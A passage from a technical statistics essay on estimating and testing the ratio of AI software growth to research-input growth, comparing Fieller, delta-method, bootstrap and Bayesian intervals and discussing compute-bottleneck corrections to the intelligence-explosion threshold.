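An interval's guaranteed coverage is its lowest coverage across all possible true growth rates. With case B's standard errors, if software grew at 1.00 a year and research input at 0.01, the true r would be 100 and the delta interval would contain it in about 14% of samples. As r rises further, coverage falls towards zero. But if the growth rates are 1.10 and 1.15, the delta interval still covers r about 90% of the time. Dufour's theorem shows that a bounded interval's coverage cannot be guaranteed without knowing something about g_I, but it does not imply that such intervals are always bad. More data would not provide a guarantee either. Hwang and Liu (1992) point out in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions for errors-in-variables* that the minimum coverage is zero at any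 fixed sample size, however large.

*Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters* objects that Fieller's method ignores the known fact that the denominator isn't zero, and may therefore give intervals that are too long. Dufour's proof already covers this case. It requires only that the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, so ruling out zero itself has no effect. For the same reason, knowing that research input has grown does not change the upper limit.

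A firm minimum for g_I puts an upper limit on r. Suppose an analyst can show that research input grew by at least 50% a year, a rate of 0.41. The upper end of the interval for g_A is 1.79, and there is a 2.5% chance that g_A is higher. Unless it is, r is at most 1.79/0.41, or about 4.4. Combining this with the lower limit of 0.29 gives a bounded interval for case B with at least 95% coverage. This approach is reasonable for AI, but a minimum of 0.20 would raise the upper limit to 8.9, so the analyst should report the assumed minimum next to the interval.

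### What 95% means for the whole line

Another objection is harder to answer. When the interval is the whole line, it is certain to contain r, so an analyst who reports "95% confidence" is understating that certainty.

Because the whole line always contains r, Fieller's other sets must contain it less than 95% of the time to keep overall coverage at 95%. Suppose the third example's numbers are the true values, with s_A = 0.9 and s_I = 1.0. Fieller's set is then the whole line in about half of all samples, and in the other half it contains r only about 90% of the time. An analyst can see which kind of set the data produced, and 95% is not the coverage rate for either kind.

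Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory of confidence intervals, accepted that the stated percentage does not apply to a single result. In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, Neyman (1956) argued that a valid probability statement about random variables usually stops being valid once someone substitutes the observed numbers. If X is normal with mean zero, the chance that X is negative is one half, but after observing X = 1.72, nobody would say that 1.72 has an even chance of being negative. On this view, a whole-line result counts as one of the method's successes. This position is consistent, but it gives little help to someone who has one data set and wants to know what to believe about r.

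Tsao (1998), in *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models*, shows that reporting Fieller's set only when it is bounded, and switching to another method when it is not, can reduce the minimum coverage of the bounded sets to zero, which confirms a conjecture of Neyman's. Suppose input truly grows at only 0.10 a year and software at 1.10, with case B's errors, so that r is 11. Fieller's set is then bounded in about 5% of samples, mostly those in which the analyst has badly overestimated input growth, and those bounded sets contain r only about 22% of the time. If input truly grows at 1.15, the bounded sets in case B contain r about 95% of the time. Selective reporting is therefore dangerous mainly when the true denominator is close to zero, which is also when the analyst will be most tempted to do it.

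### Fieller, Creasy and fiducial probability

Fieller called his limits fiducial limits, not confidence limits in Neyman's sense. Fisher had introduced fiducial probability to obtain a probability distribution for an unknown quantity from the data alone, without a Bayesian prior. At a Royal Statistical Society symposium in 1954, Fieller and Monica Creasy both applied Fisher's reasoning to the ratio of two normal means and got different answers.

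Fieller combined the two estimates into the difference D(r₀) before making any probability statement about r. Creasy followed Fisher's method for the difference between two means with unequal variances. That method gives each mean its own fiducial distribution and then derives the distribution of the combination. For the feedback parameter, with known errors and no covariance, Creasy's approach amounts to treating g_A and g_I as normal variables centred on their estimates and taking percentiles of their ratio.

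In case A, the two approaches agree to many decimal places because a negative denominator is so unlikely. In case B, the 97.5th percentile of the ratio is about 6.3, while Fieller's set has no upper limit.

According to Neyman, who opposed Fisher's approach, the discussion only added to the confusion. Fisher offered his own solution, which at least one of the two main authors admitted he or she did not understand. Another expert tentatively concluded that Fieller and Creasy might both be right but about different parameters. Fieller said of Creasy's limits, "I merely note that they are not quite the same as mine". Neyman took the episode as evidence that nobody could say what made a distribution fiducial. Statisticians more sympathetic to Fisher also saw a difficulty. Dempster's *Further Examples of Inconsistencies in the Fiducial Argument* (1963) cites the two papers as a case in which the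 same reasoning leads to incompatible results.

The impossibility theorems later settled part of the dispute. Percentiles of a ratio are always finite, so limits computed by Creasy's method cannot have 95% coverage for all possible growth rates. Case B's upper limit of 6.3 is meaningful only if one treats the growth rates themselves as random, with distributions centred on their estimates. A Bayesian can justify this with a prior that treats all growth rates as equally likely, including negative ones, but such a prior is hard to defend for AI research input.

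## Testing whether the parameter exceeds 1 without dividing

An uncertain denominator makes the size of r hard to pin down, but it does much less harm to the question of whether r is above 1. If research input is growing, g_I is positive. Multiplying both sides of g_A/g_I > 1 by g_I then gives an equivalent condition with no division:

r > 1 exactly when g_A − g_I > 0

The parameter exceeds 1 only if software efficiency grows faster than the research effort behind it. True input growth has to be positive, because multiplying both sides by a negative number would reverse the inequality. The estimate of g_I can be as noisy as case B's, or even negative, without affecting the argument.

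### The difference and its standard error

The difference between two jointly normal estimates is normal, and its mean is the true difference. It therefore has no bias to correct and no heavy tail. The test statistic is

z = (ĝ_A − ĝ_I)/√(s_A² + s_I² − 2s_AI)

This is Fieller's test at the single candidate value r₀ = 1, made one-sided because the question is whether r exceeds 1. At the 5% level, a z-score above 1.64 rejects the hypothesis that r is 1 or less.

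In case A, the difference is 1.10 − 1.15 = −0.05, with a standard error of √(0.35² + 0.25²) = 0.43. The z-score is −0.12. If r were exactly 1, a difference at least this high would occur in 55% of samples, so the one-sided p-value is 0.55. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.89 to 0.79. In case B, the standard error rises to 0.69 and the interval is −1.41 to 1.31. This interval is wide but finite, whereas the same data put no upper limit on r.

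Neither case gives evidence that r is above 1, below 1 or close to 1. With case A's errors, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting that r exceeds 1 only if the true r were at least about 1.9. Detecting an r of 1.2 equally reliably would require a standard error of 0.09. Tadepalli's growth rates are also inconclusive. They differ by 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.40, and software grows faster than input in 56% of his simulated draws.

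Positive covariance between the two errors makes the difference more precise. In case A, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error to 0.31, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise it to 0.52.

### One regression on time

With yearly data, an analyst can run the test by regressing ln(A/I) on time, which is the earlier trend regression with r₀ = 1. The slope is ĝ_A − ĝ_I. The units of A and I don't matter, because changing them affects only the intercept, not the slope.

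In the invented five-year series from earlier, the slopes were 1.10 for ln A and 1.15 for ln I. A shared shock put both 0.20 above trend in the first year, but it cancelled in ln(A/I), which was exactly on trend. Over all five years, the slope of ln(A/I) is −0.05 with a standard error of 0.067, compared with 0.096 if the covariance is ignored. The t-statistic is −0.75 with three degrees of freedom, so this test doesn't establish whether the parameter exceeds 1 either.

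A plot of ln(A/I) also helps check whether growth was balanced. If the points curve instead of following a straight line, it probably was not, and the slope is then a poor guide to r.

### Why a ratio of 2 can be weak evidence

Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is 10× a year, a log growth rate of 2.30 with a standard error of 1.26. With case A's input growth, this raises the ratio to 2.0, with a Fieller interval of −0.14 to 5.03. The difference between the two growth rates is 1.15, with a standard error of 1.28, which gives a z-score of 0.90. If r were exactly 1, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.18, which is the one-sided p-value.

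Ho's estimate of r is 2, but it would fall to 1 if software improved 3.2× a year instead of 10×, which is well inside Ho's 80% range of 2× to 50×. The ratio measures the distance from the threshold in multiples of input growth, while the strength of the evidence depends on the distance in standard errors. If s_A were 0.35, the same ratio of 2 would have a p-value of 0.004. A ratio of 1.3 could also be stronger evidence that r exceeds 1 than Ho's 2 is. For example, growth rates of 1.50 and 1.15, with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.10, would give a p-value of 0.03.

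The difference test also does not require choosing a scale, as the delta method does. For the 10× guess, a delta-method test gives a p-value of 0.20 on r and 0.12 on ln r. The difference test gives a single p-value, which is exact if the errors are normal with known standard errors. But Ho's range is a personal judgement, and computing a p-value from it means treating it as if it described repeated samples.

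### When experiments need compute

The threshold of 1 doesn't account for the compute that experiments need. Ho and Whitfill include it by combining compute K and labour L into a Cobb–Douglas research input, I = K^ε L^(1−ε), so raising labour alone by 1% raises research input by only (1 − ε)%.

Under full automation, L grows in proportion to A while K stays constant. The Jones law then makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ(1−ε)−β). Progress accelerates if that exponent is positive, which means (1 − ε)r > 1. Substituting g_A/g_I for r and multiplying by g_I gives a new difference to test:

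(1 − ε)g_A − g_I > 0

The standard error of the difference is √((1 − ε)²s_A² + s_I² − 2(1 − ε)s_AI). With ε = 2/3, Ho and Whitfill's central value, r has to exceed 3 instead of 1.

| Software growth | Condition | Difference | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year (case A) | g_A > g_I | −0.05 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 10× a year | g_A > g_I | 1.15 | 1.28 | 0.18 |
| 3× a year (case A) | g_A/3 > g_I | −0.78 | 0.28 | 0.998 |
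| 10× a year | g_A/3 > g_I | −0.38 | 0.49 | 0.78 |

The correction moves the 10× guess from above the threshold to below it, but the difference of −0.38 is less than one standard error from zero. The evidence against an explosion in Case A is weaker than the corrected z-score of −2.8 makes it look. Because the estimate is below the threshold, the relevant half of the lopsided 2024 interval is the upper one, which gives an s_A of 1.56, a standard error of 0.58 and a z-score of −1.4.

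Ho and Whitfill conclude that the correction puts all their estimates below 1. This is true of their central estimates, but their 90% interval for r in language models reaches 3.21, which is still 1.07 after dividing by three.

### The compute share as a third noisy quantity

The correction adds an uncertain ε to the two uncertain growth rates. It enters twice, because g_I = εg_K + (1 − ε)g_L also depends on it. A higher ε gives less weight to software growth and, since compute grew faster than staff, raises measured input growth. If all the errors are independent, the variance of the corrected difference is approximately

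(1 − ε)²s_A² + s_I² + (g_A + g_K − g_L)²s_ε²

where s_I is the error in input growth with ε held fixed. For the 10× guess, the last bracket is 2.30 + 1.30 − 0.85 = 2.75. The s_ε of 0.04 used earlier raises the standard error only from 0.49 to 0.50. But it reflects only different ways of counting one company's budget for 2024, and Ho and Whitfill call the share a single snapshot. An analyst who doubts that budgets reveal ε might set s_ε at 0.15, which raises the standard error to 0.64.

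Writing out g_I and rearranging shows how fast software would have to improve:

g_A > g_L + [ε/(1 − ε)]g_K

At ε = 2/3, the required rate is 0.85 + 2 × 1.30 = 3.45, or about 30× a year. It falls to about 15× if ε is 0.59 and rises to about 115× if ε is 0.75. If software improves 10× a year, the condition holds only if ε is below 0.53. This form is good for finding break-even values but bad for testing, because it divides by 1 − ε and becomes unstable when ε may be close to 1.

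### Is the correction right?

The condition for an explosion depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu derive it for three cases. If σ is above 1, abundant labour can make up for fixed compute, and the original condition r > 1 applies. If σ equals 1, the mix is Cobb–Douglas and the factor 1 − ε applies. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research input. A lasting acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which any positive β rules out, however large r is.

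The first estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and compares each company's compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies' use of it rose so much that σ came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for noisy data. The second estimate replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. This gave −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42, which suggests that labour can hardly replace such experiments. Both estimates are more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides, so neither supports the Cobb–Douglas correction, which assumes σ = 1. The correction is better seen as a middle case between two conflicting results from a small, rough data set.

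Forethought objects to treating compute as a fixed obstacle because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, which could let the same chips run more and more experiments. In the Cobb–Douglas case, though, this argument does not change the test. Suppose effective experimental compute is A^κ K, where κ measures how much software progress helps experiments. The law of motion then gains a factor of A^(κελ), which combines with A^(−β) and has the same effect as a smaller β. That smaller β also governed past growth, so the measured g_A/g_I already includes the benefit. The condition becomes easier to meet only if software progress helps experiments more in the future than it did in the past.

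Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought paper, makes a smaller correction for the loss of growth in experimental compute. He reduces his own estimate of r from about 4 to about 3, a factor of 0.75 instead of one third. He reasons that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew along with the compute supply, so laboratories never became able to run more experiments of that size, and they would lose little in an explosion on fixed hardware. In the break-even formula, this amounts to setting g_K to zero, which leaves g_A > g_L. With case A's software growth, the difference is 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25. If staff growth has a standard error of 0.25, the p-value is 0.28. But Whitfill and Wu also counted compute in large experiments, which led them to a σ near zero, and with σ that low a fixed number of experiments would stop the acceleration.

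Failing the corrected test rules out endless acceleration in the model, but not a large temporary one. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with σ at about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress roughly 30-fold before compute stopped further gains.

Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, partly because many past software gains appeared only because training runs grew, which the factor 1 − ε does not account for. He still gives about a 15% chance to software improving 100,000-fold in a year. Whitfill, who derived the correction with Ho, is less certain that the bottlenecks are strong. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, he and Tom Cunningham judge that the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, is not overwhelming,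 and that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. Because Ho and Whitfill disagree, an analyst should report the test both with and without the correction.

### What the sign leaves out

Avoiding the division does not remove the bias from unbalanced growth. For example, if g_A is shrinking by 10% a year and β = 1, the difference is too high by 0.10.

Even on a balanced path, the test doesn't show how large r is. The difference in growth rates equals (r − 1)g_I, so a difference of 0.2 means r is 1.2 if input grows at 1.0 a year, but 1.5 if it grows at 0.4. Estimating r still requires dividing by g_I.

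Forecasts of how fast progress would go require the size of r. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden simulate the process using a value for r, the initial speed-up from automation, the diminishing returns to parallel labour and the distance to the limits of software. Values of 1.1 and 3 both exceed the threshold, but with λ = 1 and no compute bottleneck, each doubling takes only 6% less time than the previous one when r is 1.1, compared with 37% less when r is 3.

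## Bootstrap intervals and when they fail

The bootstrap estimates how much r̂ would vary from sample to sample by generating thousands of artificial data sets and recomputing r̂ from each. Researchers often use it when they fit the Jones law to a time series, because it requires no formula for the error of a ratio and works for fitted exponents as well as growth rates. For a ratio, however, the ordinary versions are reliable only when the denominator is well away from zero.

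### Generating the draws

With yearly data, an analyst can resample the years:

1. List each year's software growth and input growth, as changes in ln A and ln I.
2. Draw n years at random from the n available, with replacement, keeping each year's two growth rates together.
3. Average each growth rate over the drawn years and divide.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

Keeping the pairs together preserves the covariance, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate s_AI. If good years tend to follow good years, drawing single years destroys that pattern and usually understates the error. The usual remedy is to draw blocks of consecutive years and join them until the series is long enough. Eleven years of data contain only nine overlapping three-year blocks, so block resampling is seldom practical for AI.

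Even ordinary resampling works badly with so few years. The four invented years that illustrated the jackknife allow only 4⁴ = 256 equally likely resamples. The middle 95% of their ratios runs from 0.43 to 1.83, which is much narrower than the interval of −0.01 to 3.68 that Fieller's method with Student's t gives for the same data. Resampling four years understates each standard error by 13%, because it effectively divides by n instead of n − 1. It also ignores the uncertainty in a standard error estimated from only four years. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists, reports that bootstrap intervals contain the true value slightly too rarely with fewer than about 15 observations.

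The alternative is to repeatedly simulate new data from a fitted model, treating its parameters as true, and re-estimate r each time. If a study publishes only growth rates and standard errors, the simplest model is a joint normal distribution centred on the two estimates, with variances s_A² and s_I² and covariance s_AI. Each draw gives a pair of growth rates to divide. This method works for Ho and Whitfill's quotient, which has no yearly series to resample, but it adds no information about the shape of the errors.

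### From draws to limits

There are several ways to turn the simulated ratios, r*, into a 95% interval.

- **Percentile limits** are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of r*.
- **Bias-corrected limits** use slightly different percentiles. If a share p of the draws falls below r̂, let z₀ be the z-score with probability p below it. The limits are the percentiles at Φ(2z₀ − 1.96) and Φ(2z₀ + 1.96), where Φ converts a z-score to a probability. The popular BCa version adds a term for standard errors that change with the parameter, which is zero for normal draws with known errors.
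- **Basic limits** assume that r̂ misses r in the same way that r* misses r̂. They are 2r̂ minus the 97.5th percentile and 2r̂ minus the 2.5th.
- **Studentized limits** divide r* − r̂ by a standard error recomputed for each draw. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the result, q₁ and q₂, replace −1.96 and 1.96, so the limits are r̂ − q₂ × SE and r̂ − q₁ × SE.

The table applies all four to normal draws for the running example, with delta-method standard errors in the last row.

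| Limits | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.34 to 1.99 | −1.8 to 6.3 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.34 to 1.99 | 0.17 to 8.2 |
| Basic | −0.08 to 1.57 | −4.4 to 3.7 |
| Studentized | 0.45 to 1.80 | 0.57 to 2.9 |

The choice of bootstrap interval matters less when the denominator is precise. Davison and Hinkley (1993), in *Applying the Bootstrap*, estimate the number of faults per unit length in 32 pieces of cloth. The denominator, average length, is about 16 times its standard error. The estimate is 1.51, and their bootstrap draws give percentile limits of 1.25 and 1.78 and basic limits of 1.24 and 1.77. The studentized limits should be 1.27 and 1.89, but the paper prints 1.13 and 1.75 because it adds the two quantiles, scaled by the standard error, to the estimate instead of subtracting them.

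The basic bootstrap limits are the worst choice for a skewed ratio. The simulated ratios have a long right tail, and the basic method reflects them about r̂, which puts the tail on the left and makes the lower limit negative in case A. In case B, the upper limit ranges from 2.9 to 8.2 across the rows, even though they all use the same draws. The bias correction raises the lower limit from −1.8 to 0.17 just by using the 3.4th percentile instead of the 2.5th.

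### Why percentile limits match Fieller's in case A

The percentile limits in case A are the same as Fieller's, to two decimals, and this is no coincidence. Call the simulated growth rates a* and i*. If i* is positive, then

a*/i* ≤ t exactly when a* − t i* ≤ 0

The difference a* − t i* is normal. Its mean is ĝ_A − t ĝ_I, which is D(t) in Fieller's test, and its variance is s_A² − 2t s_AI + t² s_I², which is also the variance in that test. If i* is always positive, the share of simulated ratios at or below t is therefore

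P(r* ≤ t) = Φ(−z(t))

This share is 2.5% where z(t) = 1.96 and 97.5% where z(t) = −1.96. Fieller's test begins to reject at the same points, so both methods give the same limits.

The argument fails for draws with a negative i*, but in case A these are only about 2 in a million, so the equality is almost exact.

Fieller and percentile bootstrap intervals also roughly match when the data are not normal. In *Joint Evaluation of Benefit and Risk in Ophthalmic Studies*, Atlas, Nair and Ahn simulated a device trial and estimated the share of patients who benefit divided by the share who are harmed. With 50 patients, the average Fieller interval was 2.61 to 15.73 and the average percentile interval was 2.58 to 14.33, while the average delta interval was 0.99 to 9.06. With 500 patients, the Fieller and percentile limits differed by at most 0.06.

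When the two standard errors come from separate short series, analysts can draw from t distributions instead of normal ones. Krishnamoorthy, Lv and Chakraberty (2022), in *A new confidence interval for the ratio of two normal means*, approximate the resulting percentiles with a formula equivalent to Fieller's quadratic with a separate t multiplier for each standard error. In their simulations, the intervals were usually somewhat too wide. With four observations per mean and equal variances, one-sided tests meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so about 3% of the time.

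### How they part in case B

In case B, 2.8% of draws have negative input growth, which is more than the 2.5% that belongs in each tail. Nearly all of these draws have positive software growth, so their ratios are negative. Sorting the ratios puts them at the bottom, although they come from the same part of the distribution as the largest positive ratios. A draw with input growth of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 110, and one with −0.01 gives about −110.

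As a result, the percentile interval of −1.8 to 6.3 is wrong at both ends. It includes values from −1.8 to 0.29, which Fieller's test rejects, and excludes values above 6.3, which the test does not reject. Discarding the negative draws gives an interval of 0.29 to 6.5, which looks more plausible but still excludes higher ratios that are compatible with the data.

Heitjan, Moskowitz and Whang (1999) found that reordering the draws before taking percentiles partly solves the problem. One way is to count every draw with a negative denominator as larger than any positive ratio. In case B, the interval then consists of all values from 0.29 up and all values from −42 down, which is Fieller's set. Reordering cannot help when both growth rates may be zero, because the draws then surround the origin and no draw is naturally first or last.

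If case B's growth rates are the true ones, the percentile interval contains r in about 97% of samples, slightly more than it should. It can fail when true input growth is smaller. With case B's standard errors and estimated software growth of 1.10, the upper percentile limit cannot exceed about 29, whatever the estimate of input growth. Suppose software grows at 1.00 a year and input at 0.01, so that r is 100. The delta interval contained r in about 14% of such samples, but the percentile interval would almost never contain it.

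In *Revisiting methods for calculating confidence region for ICERs*, Siani, de Peretti and Moatti (2018) examined this problem in health economics, where analysts divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit. In their French breast cancer trial, the benefit was 3.77 months without relapse with a standard error of 1.7, a z-score of 2.2. They compared six bootstrap intervals with Fieller's in simulations based on the trial, and found that Fieller's performed significantly better when the benefit was close to zero. They also object that a bootstrap always returns two numbers, even when the ratio is statistically undefined, so it doesn't warn the analyst.

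*Uncertainty of Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (1999) simulated 10,000 trials and found both methods unsatisfactory when the benefit was about zero, but little difference between them when it was significant. That judgment is too harsh on Fieller's method if it rests on the method's unbounded sets, because any method with guaranteed coverage must sometimes produce them. Franz suggests that ordinary bootstrap intervals are safe at the 95% level if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. Case A meets this condition, with a z-score of 4.6, but case B does not.

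### Why the bootstrap standard error is meaningless

Many programs report the standard deviation of the draws as the bootstrap standard error. A ratio of normal estimates has no finite variance, so this standard deviation has no finite value to approximate and tends to grow with more draws.

In case B, the chance that a simulated ratio exceeds t in magnitude is about 0.23/t for large t. The largest of N draws is typically around 0.23N, which by itself makes the standard deviation at least about 0.23√N. The standard error would be at least about 7 with 1,000 draws, 70 with 100,000, and 700 with ten million. Two analysts with the same data could easily report standard errors that differ tenfold.

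In case A, draws near zero are so rare that the standard deviation stays close to 0.43 for any ordinary number of draws. It describes the bulk of the distribution reasonably well, but adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations gives an interval of 0.12 to 1.79, which ignores the skewness, as the delta method does. Percentiles are a better summary in both cases because they exist even when the variance does not.

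### Resampling the Fieller statistic

Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, keeps the resampling but avoids the division. The procedure, for paired years, is:

1. Resample the years and compute the two average growth rates, ḡ_A* and ḡ_I*.
2. Compute T* = (ḡ_A* − r̂ ḡ_I*) divided by the standard error of that difference.
3. Repeat, and find the value q that |T*| stays below in 95% of resamples.
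4. Use q in place of 1.96 in Fieller's quadratic.

T* remains well behaved when input growth is near zero, and the quadratic can still return two half-lines or the whole line. If the draws are normal and the standard errors known, q is 1.96 and the result is Fieller's set. The method can therefore improve on Fieller's only when the errors are not normal, and Hwang proves it is more accurate then. According to Franz, its coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n as data accumulate, compared with 1/√n for Fieller's.

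Von Luxburg and Franz point out that Hwang worked out only one-sided limits. For two-sided limits, they recommend a single cut-off for both tails of T*, as in step 3, even when the data are skewed. Using a different cut-off for each tail can produce a set that is unbounded on one side and bounded on the other, which makes little sense when the sign of the denominator is in doubt. This happened in about 20 of 1,000 simulated samples.

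Their method bootstraps a separate interval for each growth rate and uses the rectangle formed by the two intervals instead of Fieller's ellipse. Each interval can be asymmetric, which would suit the 2024 estimate of software growth.

They compared the methods at a nominal coverage of 90%. With normal or exponential data, even with only 20 observations, Fieller's sets covered the true ratio slightly more than 90% of the time, Hwang's slightly less and the rectangle more. Although exponential data are strongly skewed, Hwang's theoretical advantage made little difference in practice because averages of 20 values were already close enough to normal. In his guide from the same year, Franz prefers Hwang's method for data that are not normal, but the joint paper recommends Fieller's whenever averages tend towards a normal distribution.

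The results were very different for data with tails so heavy that the variance is infinite. Coverage fell below 20% for both Fieller's and Hwang's methods, but stayed above 70% for the rectangle when it was combined with a resampling method designed for heavy tails. This matters for software because progress can come in rare jumps. A short series may contain one jump or none, so neither resampling nor a formula based on the normal distribution can show how often jumps occur.

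### American productivity: a standard error of 17.4

Erdil and colleagues bootstrapped two fits of the Jones law 100 times each. One fit uses American productivity and the estimated number of researchers from 1948 to 2014, and the other uses data on the chess engine Stockfish. Each estimate is a fitted ratio λ̂/β̂, so the denominator is now β̂. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | American productivity | Stockfish |
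|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
| λ | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| r = λ/β | 0.245 (17.4) | 0.825 (0.15) |
| Denominator z-score | 2.2 | 7.2 |

The standard error of 17.4 is 71 times the estimate. One run could produce an error this large. If λ = −0.35 and β = −0.002, r is 175, and one value of that size among 100 gives a standard deviation of about 17.5. Erdil and colleagues recognise that the true standard error is infinite. They trace the problem to the 6 runs with negative λ. A negative λ would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Keeping only the runs with positive λ gives a median r of 0.251 and a standard error of 0.056.

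The conditioned estimate has a rough 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.36, which excludes zero only because Erdil and colleagues removed the runs that gave estimates of zero or below. The data do not rule out λ = 0, in which case r is also zero. The z-score for λ is 1.33/0.82 = 1.6, and they report a p-value of 0.13 from a likelihood-ratio test. They disclose the removal and conclude that the data give only weak evidence that the number of researchers affects productivity at all.

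Requiring λ to be positive is a reasonable assumption, since few economists think research does harm, but it also removes most of the runs with β near zero. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, so raising λ and β together changes the fit little, and errors in the two estimates tend to move together. If their correlation is 0.95, runs with β = 0 have an average λ of −0.35. Dropping runs with negative λ therefore hides the unstable denominator without fixing it. A few runs in ten thousand would still combine a positive λ with a β close enough to zero to make r larger than 1 in magnitude. If the estimates are jointly normal, the variance of r conditional on a positive λ is still infinite, but 94 runs are unlikely to show it.

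Fieller's method works with the same figures without discarding anything. It requires the correlation between the two errors, which Erdil and colleagues show in a scatter plot of the runs but do not report as a number.

| Correlation between errors in λ and β | Fieller 95% interval for r |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.06 to 2.84 |
| 0.95 (illustrative) | −0.46 to 0.34 |

Both intervals must contain zero, because testing r = 0 is the same as testing λ = 0, which involves neither β nor the correlation. With a correlation of 0.95, the delta method, which uses a straight-line approximation near the estimate, gives a standard error of 0.056, the same as the conditioned figure. Conditioning therefore understates the uncertainty about low values of r, just as the delta method does.

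An analyst who is sure that λ and β are positive can restrict the second interval to values above zero, which leaves 0 to 0.34 and keeps the full 95% coverage. Fieller's interval excludes r = 1 whenever the correlation between the estimation errors is above about 0.64. It probably is, because the series themselves have a correlation of 0.974. If the model is right, the data therefore show that r is below 1 for the American economy, although they barely show that it is above zero.

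### Stockfish: a good interval and a bad ratio

The Stockfish fit has none of these problems. Erdil and colleagues converted the engine's playing strength into an efficiency factor at 255 dates and measured input as the daily number of tests run on Fishtest, the project's public testing platform. These two series are much less closely related than the American ones, so the fit can separate λ from β. The hypothesis that λ is zero has a p-value of 0.004.

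The three published standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the errors in λ and β. With that correlation, Fieller's interval is 0.54 to 1.15, and the delta method's is 0.53 to 1.12. The choice of method hardly matters here because the denominator is 7.2 standard errors from zero. A standard error based on 100 runs is uncertain by about 7%, which moves the delta method's upper limit by 0.02, about as much as switching methods does.

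These intervals account for sampling error within the model, but not for the possibility that volunteers run more tests when progress looks promising, which would make input partly a result of progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for a variable that could correct for this but found none, and they do not know in which direction it would bias r.

Stockfish's efficiency grew at 55% a year and its input at 23%, so the ratio of growth rates is 0.55/0.23 ≈ 2.4, nearly three times the fitted r of 0.825. Suppose the two growth rates have independent standard errors, each equal to 10% of the rate. Fieller's interval for the ratio is then 1.8 to 3.2. This interval is valid for g_A/g_I, but it excludes every value in the fitted interval for r, and an analyst who treated it as an interval for r would conclude that r is well above 1.

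The gap arises because λ is small and input grew slowly, so growth had little time to become balanced. Efficiency growth that slows by about 17% a year would be enough to explain the gap, according to the formula for unbalanced growth. The data also contain a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. The fitted model allows for jumps, but resampling yearly growth rates would handle this one badly, because a resample of eleven years omits the jump 35% of the time and includes it at least twice 26% of the time.

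The larger problem is that the ratio of growth rates may not equal r, and bootstrapping the growth rates would not reveal this. The resampled ratios would centre on roughly 2.4 either way, because resampling reproduces the average growth rates in the data.

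## Bayesian and simulation-based intervals

Most published intervals for AI software come from a simulation that looks much like the parametric bootstrap. An analyst chooses a distribution for each growth rate, draws thousands of pairs, divides one rate by the other in each pair, and reports percentiles of the ratios. Each drawn value is a possible true growth rate, and the distribution describes how plausible the analyst considers each value, whereas a bootstrap draw is an estimate that another sample might have produced.

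To obtain these distributions, a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. The analyst then multiplies the prior by the probability of the data at each value and rescales the result so that it totals 1. This gives the posterior distribution, and a range that contains 95% of it is a 95% credible interval. Many simulations skip this calculation and take their distributions directly from published ranges or from judgement. They still depend on a prior, but the analyst doesn't state it.

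### How the prior sets the upper limit

The simplest prior is flat, treating every value of g_A and g_I as equally plausible. If the errors are normal and of known size, the posterior is the same joint normal distribution that the parametric bootstrap uses. The resulting percentiles of the ratio match Fieller's limits when g_I is clearly positive, as in case A. In case B they do not match, and the interval depends heavily on the prior for g_I. In the table, the prior for g_A stays flat and the prior for g_I varies. "Flat in logs" means that g_I is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1.

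| Prior for g_I | 95% interval for r, case A | 95% interval for r, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, negative values allowed | 0.34 to 1.99 | −1.8 to 6.3 |
| Flat above 0 | 0.34 to 1.99 | 0.29 to 6.5 |
| Flat above 0.41 (50% a year) | 0.34 to 1.98 | 0.28 to 2.6 |
| Flat in logs above 0.1 | 0.36 to 2.2 | 0.35 to 9.6 |
| Flat in logs above 0.01 | 0.36 to 2.2 | 0.38 to 80 |
| Flat in logs above 0.001 | 0.36 to 2.2 | 0.41 to about 730 |

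In case A, the data make small values of g_I so unlikely that all six priors give similar limits. In case B, the lower limit hardly changes among priors that exclude negative growth, but the upper limit ranges from 2.6 to about 730. Fieller's set for the same data has no upper limit, so any finite upper limit in case B comes from the prior. The flat prior above zero makes input growth between 0 and 0.01 a hundred times less likely than growth between 0 and 1, so it is not neutral about small values. The log prior does not penalize small values in this way, and the upper limit rises without bound as the prior's minimum approaches zero.

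The best way to get a useful upper limit on r is to find evidence for a minimum value of g_I, the growth rate of research input. If research input has certainly grown by at least 50% a year, r is below 2.6 with 97.5% probability. The worst-case limit calculated earlier for the same minimum was 4.4. The Bayesian limit is lower because the calculation averages over all values of g_I above the minimum instead of assuming the least favourable one.

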